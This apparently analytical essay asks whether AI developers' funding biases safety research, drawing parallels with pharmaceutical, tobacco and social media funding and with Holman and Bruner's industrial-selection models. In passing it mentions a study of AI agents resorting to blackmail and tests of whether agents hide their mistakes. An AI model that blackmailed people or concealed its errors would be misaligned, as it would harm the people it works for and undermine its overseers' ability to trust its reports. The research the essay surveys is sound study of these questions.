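The 19 comparisons of topics are the most useful model for studying AI safety funding. Anyone with a list of a developer's grants could sort them by subject and compare them with grants from philanthropies and governments. This would show which questions the developer avoids funding, which Strauss and colleagues' data on AI papers couldn't show.

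### What registration and disclosure rules changed

Medicine's main remedy for missing trials and altered outcomes is registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public register before enrolling the first patient, and a 2007 American law requires the results of many trials to go into a public database. Readers can now compare a published paper with the registered plan, or notice that a registered trial never produced a paper. Registration doesn't stop a company from testing its drug against a weak alternative, because the company can register that choice too, and it can't reveal trials the company decided not to run.

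*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* shows more recently that openness and favourable results can coexist. Of 409 company-funded trials, 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% where companies were the only funders and 80% where they shared the cost. The share among all company-funded trials is probably lower, because these were among the most cited trials and successful treatments attract citations.

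Full protocols were available for 88% of those 409 trials and statistical plans for 82%. Yet trials with an available protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as those without one (90% against 84%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only five trials simply made their data available to others. Outsiders could therefore check the plans for most trials but could seldom rerun the analysis.

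Disclosure rules show readers who funded a paper, which helps them decide how closely to check it, but don't necessarily reveal what the funder did. One study that challenged the evidence on passive smoking acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". According to Bero, the acknowledgement left out that a law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised the research. The paper's sole author was an industry consultant. One of the original Japanese investigators, who hadn't known about the publication, still had the full data and showed that including it changed the conclusion.

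Some journals now ask authors to describe the sponsor's role in designing, running and publishing a study, but this was not yet widespread in 2017, according to Medical Xpress (2017). An AI safety paper could easily do the same by stating whether the developer suggested the question, chose the models for comparison, supplied the data or commented on a draft.

Some journals stopped relying on disclosure for tobacco-funded research and refused to publish it. The American Thoracic Society's two journals adopted this policy in December 1995. A month later the editors of the British Medical Journal called it misguided and a threat to science, but by 2013 their own journal had adopted a similar one. A ban denies the industry the prestige of publishing in a good journal, but it also excludes honest research that embarrasses the funder. It would have excluded Friedman's study of smokers' hearts,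 and it would exclude the Anthropic fellows' study of blackmail by AI agents if journals applied the same rule to AI developers.

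## Does Big Tech funding of academic research show the same pattern?

Researchers who study technology companies' influence on universities have found that company money is common and that authors often don't disclose it. They haven't yet compared the conclusions of company-funded studies with those of other studies, which is the comparison that made the medical evidence so strong. Instead they have counted professors with company grants, citations to company-funded papers and authors with undisclosed ties. The counts come from fields related to AI safety: AI ethics, AI research in general and social media.

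### The Grey Hoodie Project

The comparison with tobacco owes much to two brothers who were graduate students in Toronto and at Harvard. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, took their title from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit scientists. They attribute four aims to tobacco companies' funding of universities:

- to look socially responsible
- to influence universities' events and decisions
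- to influence which questions individual scientists study
- to find receptive academics whom the companies can use

They argue that technology companies' funding can serve the same aims, but they don't claim to prove that the companies intend this. Tobacco companies' intentions came out only in lawsuits.

The evidence for a parallel between Big Tech and tobacco funding is uneven. In the tobacco example of influence on universities' decisions, Imperial Tobacco openly retaliated against the University of Toronto. It stopped funding a law faculty conference after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain that had sold tobacco to a minor. The nearest technology example is Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about its funders' ethical problems. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the funding may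 not be why it has said so little.

The case is firmer on conferences. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser who worked or had recently worked for a large technology company. The exception was about AI in financial services and featured four heads of AI from big banks.

The paper's best-known numbers come from the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. The brothers looked up 267 tenure-track research professors and noted whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mohamed Abdalla said in an interview that they drew up the list after asking researchers in his department which companies counted as Big Tech (Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic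 Integrity*, 2020). They also made a broader count that included graduate funding and past jobs, including internships.

| Professors | Ever won company funding | Ever had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These shares leave out everyone whose funding the brothers couldn't determine. For grants and awards, that was 118 of the 267. The overall share would be 29% if none of those 118 had company money and 73% if all of them did.

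Abdalla and Abdalla conclude from the 58% that companies can influence what AI ethics professors work on. But the share is the same among AI professors in general, so it isn't evidence that companies single out ethics. A small prize from ten years ago also counts the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today, and the figure can't show whether anyone changed topic.

The brothers also collected commentary on AI and society published in *Nature* and *Science* since 2015. Of the 17 pieces they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. One old consulting job was enough for a piece to count, so the figure is better evidence of overlap between academia and industry than of influence.

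The paper divided its readers. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at another conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". The brothers admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues kept assuring them that peer review would catch any bias, even though medicine had peer review too. They also list weaknesses in the analogy. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm has hurt democracy than that smoking has killed someone. The comparison probably attracted readers, but it also made a count of past grants sound like proof of corruption.

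Google has used the same reasoning when it suited the company, questioning critical work by Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, another technology company, was funding the group.

### Company money in AI papers

Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower figure. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying funders mainly from acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51%.

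This is consistent with the 52% in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, because a professor counts as funded after one grant in a whole career, while a paper counts only if its authors thank a company for supporting that work. Authors sometimes forget to do so, and they may not think of credits or access to a model as funding, so the 10% is a minimum. But the study counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit, so the figure includes many companies outside Big Tech.

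The sample has other gaps. NeurIPS was missing from the database, so Gnewuch and colleagues replaced it with a smaller conference. They didn't separate safety research from other research. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, before nearly all of today's developer-funded safety programmes existed.

Other researchers cite company-funded papers more often:

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
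|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians are the most useful numbers here, although they don't adjust for subject, year or the authors' fame. The last row may also include papers by companies' own employees, who have no outside funder to acknowledge.

Gnewuch and colleagues also report a less reliable comparison, in which 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. They got these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. Dividing it by the number of papers favours small groups, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest. For example, ten papers with ten citations each have an h-index of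 10, which gives a ratio of 100%. A hundred papers with ten citations each have the same h-index but a ratio of only 10%.

The researchers also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. That figure comes from a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared to give the share of variation, so the correct figure is just under 2%.

The paper's evidence of insularity is weaker than its title suggests. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers have an even stronger tendency to cite others in their own category. Company-funded papers draw on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. The work they cite is also about three months newer on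 average.

The citation gap is harder to dismiss. If company-funded papers reach more readers, their research questions will have more influence on what other people study, even if every result is sound. But the gap may exist because companies are good at picking researchers who would have been highly cited anyway.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The best evidence on disclosure comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, which cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five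 at *Science*.

| Where the tie appears | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper, including the two rows above | 20% |
| Anywhere in public records, including the paper | 49% |

A reader who checked every line of these papers would have found fewer than half of the ties. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

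The 49% includes ties other than funding, and the most common was a past collaboration. A study of Twitter counts if one author recently wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defend this by arguing that a finding about one platform can affect all of them. That is a sensible standard for disclosure, but a shared paper with a Microsoft employee is weak evidence of influence over research on Twitter.

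Larger teams also raise the figure. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but if authors teamed up at random, a three-author paper would have a 51% chance of including at least one author with a tie.

In other ways the count is probably too low, because it relies on publicly disclosed funding. For academics who edited the papers, the researchers could compare public records with CVs, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If the records for authors are as incomplete, many more papers may have ties to companies, though some of the missing grants will have gone to people already in the count.

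Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar gap in their 2025 perspective article on the technology industry. Meta's research website named more than a thousand people who had won its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't think researchers are hiding anything. Several authors disclosed company funding and declared no competing interests in the same paper, which suggests that they didn't see a grant as a competing interest.

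Some critics of industry funding have industry ties themselves. Jevin West, one of the four researchers behind the 2026 study, was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money. He and a coauthor also belong to a university centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft. The researchers disclosed all of this. Barring everyone with such ties from assessing this research would exclude some of the people who know most about it.

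Company support goes to a small group of authors. For each author, the researchers counted the years in which each company provided funding or collaborated, then added the counts across companies. The average total per author was 1.27 and the highest was 33. The top tenth of authors had 79% of the combined total.

These well-connected people also publish the most. Researchers with three or more social media papers in these journals probably had an industry tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The companies may have been drawn to researchers who were already prominent, or access to company data may have helped them become so.

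The researchers also grouped the papers into five subjects by the references they shared. If company ties were unrelated to subject, about half the papers in each group should have had one. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and network analysis. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests whether they will pass on false headlines. They were less common in research on platform dynamics, where a study is more likely to reveal faults in the product.

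This fits "industrial distraction", in which companies support good research that attributes harm to other causes. But the mental health result fits less well. Evidence that social media harms teenagers could be at least as damaging to Meta as evidence about its algorithms, yet industry-tied researchers were neither scarce nor unusually common in that group. The study also didn't check whether authors with industry ties reached different conclusions from other authors on the same subject.

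### The 79.9% estimate

Editors and reviewers can have industry ties too. The researchers identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. None of the published papers mentioned these ties. About 11% of the papers that industry-tied editors handled were by their own recent coauthors. The researchers found no such cases among editors without ties.

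Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 79.9% of papers have at least one author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie, with a credible interval of 74% to 85%. They call this share industrial saturation.

Most of that figure comes from ties the researchers found, and the rest is an estimate. They found that 194 papers, or 66%, had an author or editor with a tie. The reviewers of the other 101 papers were mostly anonymous, but 82 reviewers of papers in the sample had agreed to be named, and 29.9% of those reviewers had a tie. If each of the 101 papers had two reviewers with that same chance of a tie, about 51% of them would have at least one reviewer with a tie, bringing the total to roughly 83%. The researchers' own model gives 79.9%.

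The calculation assumes that reviewers who let journals name them are like those who don't, and that reviewers of papers by independent authors are as likely to have ties as reviewers of other papers. If only 10% of the anonymous reviewers had ties, the total would be about 72%. It can't fall below 66%, so these assumptions matter less than they might seem to.

A bigger problem is that Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured contact with industry, which doesn't always lead to influence, yet they write that no more than one paper in five is likely to be "independent of industry influence". For example, a paper that is highly critical of Meta, by authors with no industry ties, would count towards the 79.9% if one of its reviewers had written a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier.

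### Meta's 2020 election studies

Among studies done with a company's permission, the closest parallel began in spring 2020, when Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. The two academics who led the outside team already had ties to Meta. They could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing project with the company.

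The formal terms favored the academics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text, and Meta couldn't censor findings. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

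Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its rapporteur. He attended 350 online meetings, read internal documents and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

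The academics never had the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's staff run an analysis on a shared screen, but they couldn't explore the data on their own computers. They also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another group on the project was working with some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

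Meta also limited what the academics could test. They could turn features off or show people posts in reverse chronological order, but Meta refused to let some of them design new kinds of feed that might reduce polarisation. The studies could therefore show what happened when people lost parts of Facebook, but not whether a new feed design would be better.

The order of the papers probably helped the company as well. Of the 17 planned, Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. This order was reasonable, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. But when the first four papers came out in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for America's political divisions.

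Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of the platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Some of the academics and *Science* objected. Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. The academics had full control over the text of their papers, but not over what Meta said about them. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers but held it back after the academic leaders protested.

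### The emergency measures

A more serious problem emerged in 2024. One of the experiments, published in *Science*, compared Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed with a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed, so the algorithm appeared to protect users against misinformation.

But Facebook's feed was unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims about voter fraud, and that the earlier paper hadn't reported them. Using a different set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021.

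As a rough estimate, suppose the emergency measures cut the ordinary feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the whole experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ordinary feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, not 41% less. Since the experiment began almost six weeks before election day, the gap would more likely have been around 32%, so the original result would be smaller but would still hold. This estimate is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and misinformation may have surged after the election for other reasons.

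The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their conclusions but agreed that readers shouldn't apply them to other periods. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the project's researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The editor of *Science* told the *Wall Street Journal* that the paper didn't need a correction (reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). He published an editorial about the problem anyway, because another election was coming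 and people were still citing the paper.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring their pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the data well, but it implies that Meta acted to influence the study, which nobody has shown. Meta had an obvious reason to fight false claims of fraud after a disputed election, with or without a study. The episode matters because the academics had an unusually strong agreement, and it still didn't ensure that the published paper described how Meta had changed the product during the experiment.

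Their other criticism concerns statistics. In one of the election studies, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.015) until the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested (0.076). Meta's own researchers had earlier used a threshold of 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits, so the corrected result would have counted as significant there. The academics were right to make the correction, and the objection applies better to Meta's use of a looser threshold when studying benefits.

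A company can also stop giving researchers access. Meta did not repeat the project for the 2024 presidential election, according to a letter to the company from US senator Ed Markey. In August 2024, it closed a tool that many researchers had used to follow what spread on its platforms. Even Bagchi and colleagues depended on a dataset that Meta had chosen to release and hadn't updated since 2022.

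Outside researchers have since found a way to do some of this work without the platform's cooperation. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) discusses one such experiment, which reordered the posts in people's feeds and changed how they felt about political opponents.

### How well the comparison fits AI safety

AI developers control data much as Meta does. Only they have records of how people use their chatbots and can show outsiders an unreleased model. Researchers who work from such records face the same risk as Meta's partners did. They may get honest answers to their questions without learning what else they should have asked.

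The emergency measures also have a close parallel. A developer can update a model that runs on its own computers, or the filters around it, while outside researchers are testing it. It may have excellent reasons, such as an attack that week. But a group that measured how often an agent hides its mistakes could then be describing a product that existed for only a month. Researchers can protect themselves by recording the exact version they used, repeating some early tests at the end, and asking the developer to list every change made during the study. They don't need these precautions for a model they have downloaded, since the company can't alter their copy.

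Developers also choose their partners, much as Meta did, by selecting their own fellows and deciding who may test a model before its release. If prominence in AI safety comes to depend on that access, the field could come to resemble social media research, where almost everyone who publishes often in the top journals has ties to industry. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has already happened.

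The disclosure figures for social media research may not apply to AI safety research. Much AI safety research appears first as a preprint or a blog post, with no editor to ask about competing interests, which could make disclosure worse. The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the problems. However, several safety organisations publish lists of their funders, which few university researchers do. Checking a few hundred safety papers against CVs and lists of grants, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media research, could settle the matter.

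In other respects the comparison with tobacco is poor. Developers, like drug companies, can often use safety findings to improve their products. But a company won't necessarily act on a finding if doing so is expensive. Meta withdrew emergency measures that seem to have reduced misinformation. Some employees said it did so to protect growth, according to reporting that Bagchi and colleagues cite. AI developers could likewise disregard safety research that calls for a slower or less engaging product.

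Outsiders can also test AI models directly, which makes a larger difference. Anyone with an account can ask a released model thousands of questions, and anyone with suitable computers can study an open-weight model in private. MATS fellows used public access to show they could recover encrypted reasoning from models made by three developers. By contrast, the 2020 experiments on Facebook's feed probably couldn't have happened without Meta's cooperation.

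This advantage applies to research on how models behave, but not to research on how they affect people. To study whether chatbots make psychosis worse, researchers need usage records, medical records or thousands of volunteers, just as they do to study Instagram's effects on teenagers. The social media evidence is therefore a good guide to company-funded research on mental health, persuasion or children, but a much weaker guide to research on jailbreaks or interpretability.

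The most important comparison with medicine can't be made, because none of the studies of Big Tech funding described here compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI safety papers. Strauss and colleagues compared topics rather than conclusions. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether developers' money makes safety findings more favourable.

It looks feasible to test whether papers funded by Big Tech report favourable findings more often than other papers. If the effect were as large as in drug trials, with favourable findings in about 64% of funded papers and 50% of others, researchers would need roughly 200 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The papers would have to address the same question, such as how well a particular safeguard works, and the people grading the conclusions shouldn't know who funded each paper.

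Deciding which findings favour a developer would be harder. In a drug trial, the sponsor wants its drug to work, but a safety finding such as the blackmail result can both embarrass a developer and support its public arguments. The graders could avoid most of this difficulty by grading only narrow claims about named products, where a company clearly gains if its safeguard works and loses if it fails.

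## When funded researchers agree with their funder, was it selection or steering?

If a comparison showed that papers funded by AI developers reported favourable findings more often than other papers, the cause could be selection, steering or both.

The gap is the sum of the two. Let *F* be the share of favourable findings among funded researchers and *U* the share among unfunded ones. Let *N* be the share that the funded researchers would have reported if nobody had funded them. Then:

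*F* − *U* = (*N* − *U*) + (*F* − *N*)

*F* is the rate at which funded researchers agree with their funder, *U* is the rate among unfunded researchers, and *N* is the rate at which the funded researchers would have agreed without the money. Selection is *N* − *U*, the gap that would exist without the money, and steering is *F* − *N*, the change the money causes. *F* and *U* can be calculated from published papers, but nobody can observe *N*, so every method of separating selection from steering has to estimate it.

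### A worked example

Imagine 100 researchers who test AI safeguards. Half are sympathetic to the developers' approach and half are critical. Of the sympathisers' findings, 60% are favourable, compared with 30% of the critics' findings. All the researchers are honest, and their results differ because they choose different tests. For example, the critics might give an attacker a month to break a safeguard, while the sympathisers might allow an afternoon.

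In a hypothetical field of 50 sympathisers and 50 critics, 60% of the sympathisers' findings and 30% of the critics' findings favour a company. If the company funds 16 sympathisers and 4 critics, the share of favourable findings is 54% among the funded researchers [(16 × 60% + 4 × 30%) ÷ 20] and about 43% among the rest. Selection produces this gap of 11 percentage points without the company influencing what anyone writes.

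If the money also makes every funded researcher five percentage points more likely to report a favourable finding, the share who do so rises to 59% and the gap to 16 points. An outsider who sees only the totals can't infer that five-point effect, because steering would not be needed to produce the same totals if the sympathisers' true rate were about 68% and the critics' about 24%.

| What happened | Funded | Unfunded | Gap |
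|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 54% | 43% | 11 points |
| Selection and five points of steering | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Selection only, with sympathisers at 68% and critics at 24% | 59% | 43% | 16 points |

An outsider who knew each researcher's views before the grant could compare funded sympathisers with unfunded ones. The figures would be 65% for the funded and 60% for the unfunded if there was steering, and the same for both if there wasn't. But old papers are a crude guide to someone's views, and a company that has talked to an applicant, or employed them as an intern, may know much more than an outsider does.

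Steering can also leave the gap unchanged. If all 100 researchers hope for the next grant and soften their findings by five points, the shares become 59% and 48%. The gap is still 11 points, as it was with selection alone, even though the money has influenced everyone.

### The heart drugs

The philosophers of science Holman and Bruner (2017) introduced the idea of industrial selection, that a company can bias a field simply by choosing whom to fund, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Their main example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives.

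Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed this idea in 1979, but he warned that the drugs could worsen some irregular heartbeats and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to show. A study of survival takes years and costs far more.

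Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth. They also arranged for him to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive", and researchers with other views attended but didn't get to present them. The favoured researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. During the 1980s their method became the usual one, even among cardiologists who received no money from the companies.

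In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Several company-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had bought them. The method Morganroth recommended in 1986 was also much the same as the one he had recommended in 1978, before he worked with the companies.

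The case involved some steering as well as selection. Winkle had company funding at first, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. They were choosing whom to fund, but their choice also gave any colleague who heard about it a reason to be careful. The mistake had other causes too. The theory seemed obvious to doctors at the time, according to the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of medical testing, and the early trials were too small to reveal the deaths.

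AI safety research also uses quick tests in place of slow measurements. A researcher can measure in an afternoon how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but learning whether criminals get useful help from it takes much longer. A developer that preferred to fund the quick test, perhaps only because it wanted results before the next release, could help make refusal rates the field's standard measure of safety. There is no evidence that developers' money has done this, and researchers without such money also use the quick tests because they are cheap.

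### How industrial selection works

A sceptic might suspect that the money had influenced the cardiologists without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer simulation in which it couldn't:

1. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug works for 45% of patients, and 50% recover without it, but the researchers don't know this.
2. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option they currently think is better, on between 50 and 100 patients. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.
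3. Each researcher has a method of measuring success that makes an option look somewhat better or worse than it is.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes over and copies the method of someone in the group, most often someone productive.
5. A company pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round for anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points.

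These simulated researchers responded only to evidence, so the company could not steer them. Its funding still made the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced that likelihood further. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no basis for favouring some over others.

Much of the damage comes from how newcomers are trained. In a group of 20 where everyone runs 75 trials a round, each researcher has a 5% chance of training the next newcomer. If the company pays for one of them to run 100 extra trials, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%.

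The worked example, in which the company funds 32% of sympathisers and 8% of critics, gives a rough idea of how this accumulates. Suppose a grant doubles a researcher's output, researchers pass on their methods to the next generation in proportion to their output, and the company keeps funding the same share of each group. Sympathisers would grow from 50% of the field to 55% after one generation and 73% after five. Over those five generations, the average researcher's share of favourable findings would rise from 45% to 52%, and every researcher could truthfully say that the money had never affected their work.

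By then, many unfunded researchers would also have learned the favoured method, and their findings would resemble those of the funded group. A study that only compared the two groups might therefore find little sign of bias just when the whole field had become biased.

A simulation can show that something is possible, but not how often or how fast it happens. The simulated researchers in Holman and Bruner's model never argue about methods or notice that a colleague's results look odd. Real scientists do, and cardiologists eventually ran the trial that settled the matter, though they took about a decade.

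### Sharing honest results selectively

A company can also mislead people with research it never paid for. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a related simulation that adds policy makers, who do no research but listen to some of the scientists, and a propagandist, who passes on to them only the honest results that happen to support the wrong answer. In many runs, the scientists came to agree on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

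The propagandist relies on small studies that mislead by chance. Suppose a new treatment works for 55% of patients and the old one for 50%. In a study of ten patients, the new treatment has about a 26% chance of working for fewer than five, which would make it look worse than the old one. That chance falls to about 13% in a study of 100 patients and to less than 0.1% in a study of 1,000. If 20 scientists each run a study of ten patients, about five of them will produce a result the propagandist can use.

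Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists. But when each could listen to only a few, they often did worse as more scientists joined the field, because the propagandist had more misleading results to share. Some of the effect came from policy makers hearing the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this repetition, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern remained.

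Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a company that runs its own honest studies and hides the unwelcome ones. Such a company does best by making its studies as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly support the truth. However, they judged that sharing other people's results was the better strategy when the field was large and the question hard, since it costs less and is harder to detect.

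The formula doesn't include this kind of influence. Funded and unfunded researchers could report favourable findings equally often while a company's lobbyists showed regulators only the favourable ones. The company may not need to persuade anyone that its product is safe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that convincing regulators that scientists still disagree can be enough.

Selective sharing and industrial selection also reinforce each other, because a company that funds researchers whose work suits its interests has more favourable results to publicise. For example, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was useful to the industry because it pointed to a cause other than cigarettes.

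Larger samples protect against selective sharing but not against industrial selection. A group can test an AI agent 10,000 times for little money, so chance produces few misleading results for anyone to misuse. But if the group counts the agent as hiding a mistake only when it denies the mistake under questioning, all 10,000 tests are biased in the same way. Selective sharing is therefore probably a greater danger in studies of how AI affects people, where samples are often small, while industrial selection is probably a greater danger in tests of the models themselves.

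### What it takes to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether money changes what scientists study comes from public and charitable funders, not AI developers. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists towards a new topic. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a subject it has chosen. Myers estimated how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and how close the subject was to their earlier work, accounting for how applicants respond to competition.

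How close a scientist's work was to a funding call mattered much more than money. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers calculated in a working paper that moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, which he called a "qualitatively small" change of direction, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). The published abstract gives no figure, only "a substantial amount of funding".

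If AI safety researchers found it as hard to change topics as the scientists Myers studied, OpenAI's mental health grants of up to $100,000 would mostly have gone to people already working on something similar, which is selection. But AI safety researchers can probably switch more easily, because someone who studies language models can often reuse the same code and computers, while a biologist may need new equipment and years of training. Myers also measured only changes in topic. Funding may influence conclusions more easily, since a researcher can soften an abstract without retraining.

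A Swedish study, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists work on. It covered 21 calls that an independent research foundation issued between 2011 and 2018, each for research on a subject the foundation had chosen. Of the 1,234 applications, 152 won. Mancuso and Broström used software that measures text similarity to compare each call with scientists' papers from five years before it to five years after. They matched applicants with scientists who could have applied but didn't, who had similar careers, and whose earlier work was equally close to the subject.

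| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call's subject (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016 (no significant difference) |

Applicants moved towards the subject, but winning the money made no detectable difference. A shift of 0.123 standard deviations is small and would take someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. Mancuso and Broström found the absence of any extra shift particularly striking among junior winners, who might seem the easiest to steer, and among men.

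They suggest that writing an application gives scientists new ideas and collaborators, which they keep whether or not they win. But some applicants may have already planned to change direction and applied for that reason. The two groups followed similar trends before the calls, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a plan doesn't show up in papers until later.

If writing the application itself steers researchers, a developer's call for proposals could influence many who never receive its money. OpenAI's mental health grants, for example, drew far more applicants than the company could fund. The list of topics might matter more than the choice of winners, and the company would influence the applicants it rejected without paying them.

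### When public money disappears

Better evidence that the source of money matters comes from sudden funding cuts. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) followed about 18,000 people paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They identified 61 narrow fields in which federal funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. They then compared the 1,300 people who had relied on those fields for most of their funding with 16,700 whose fields had no such cut.

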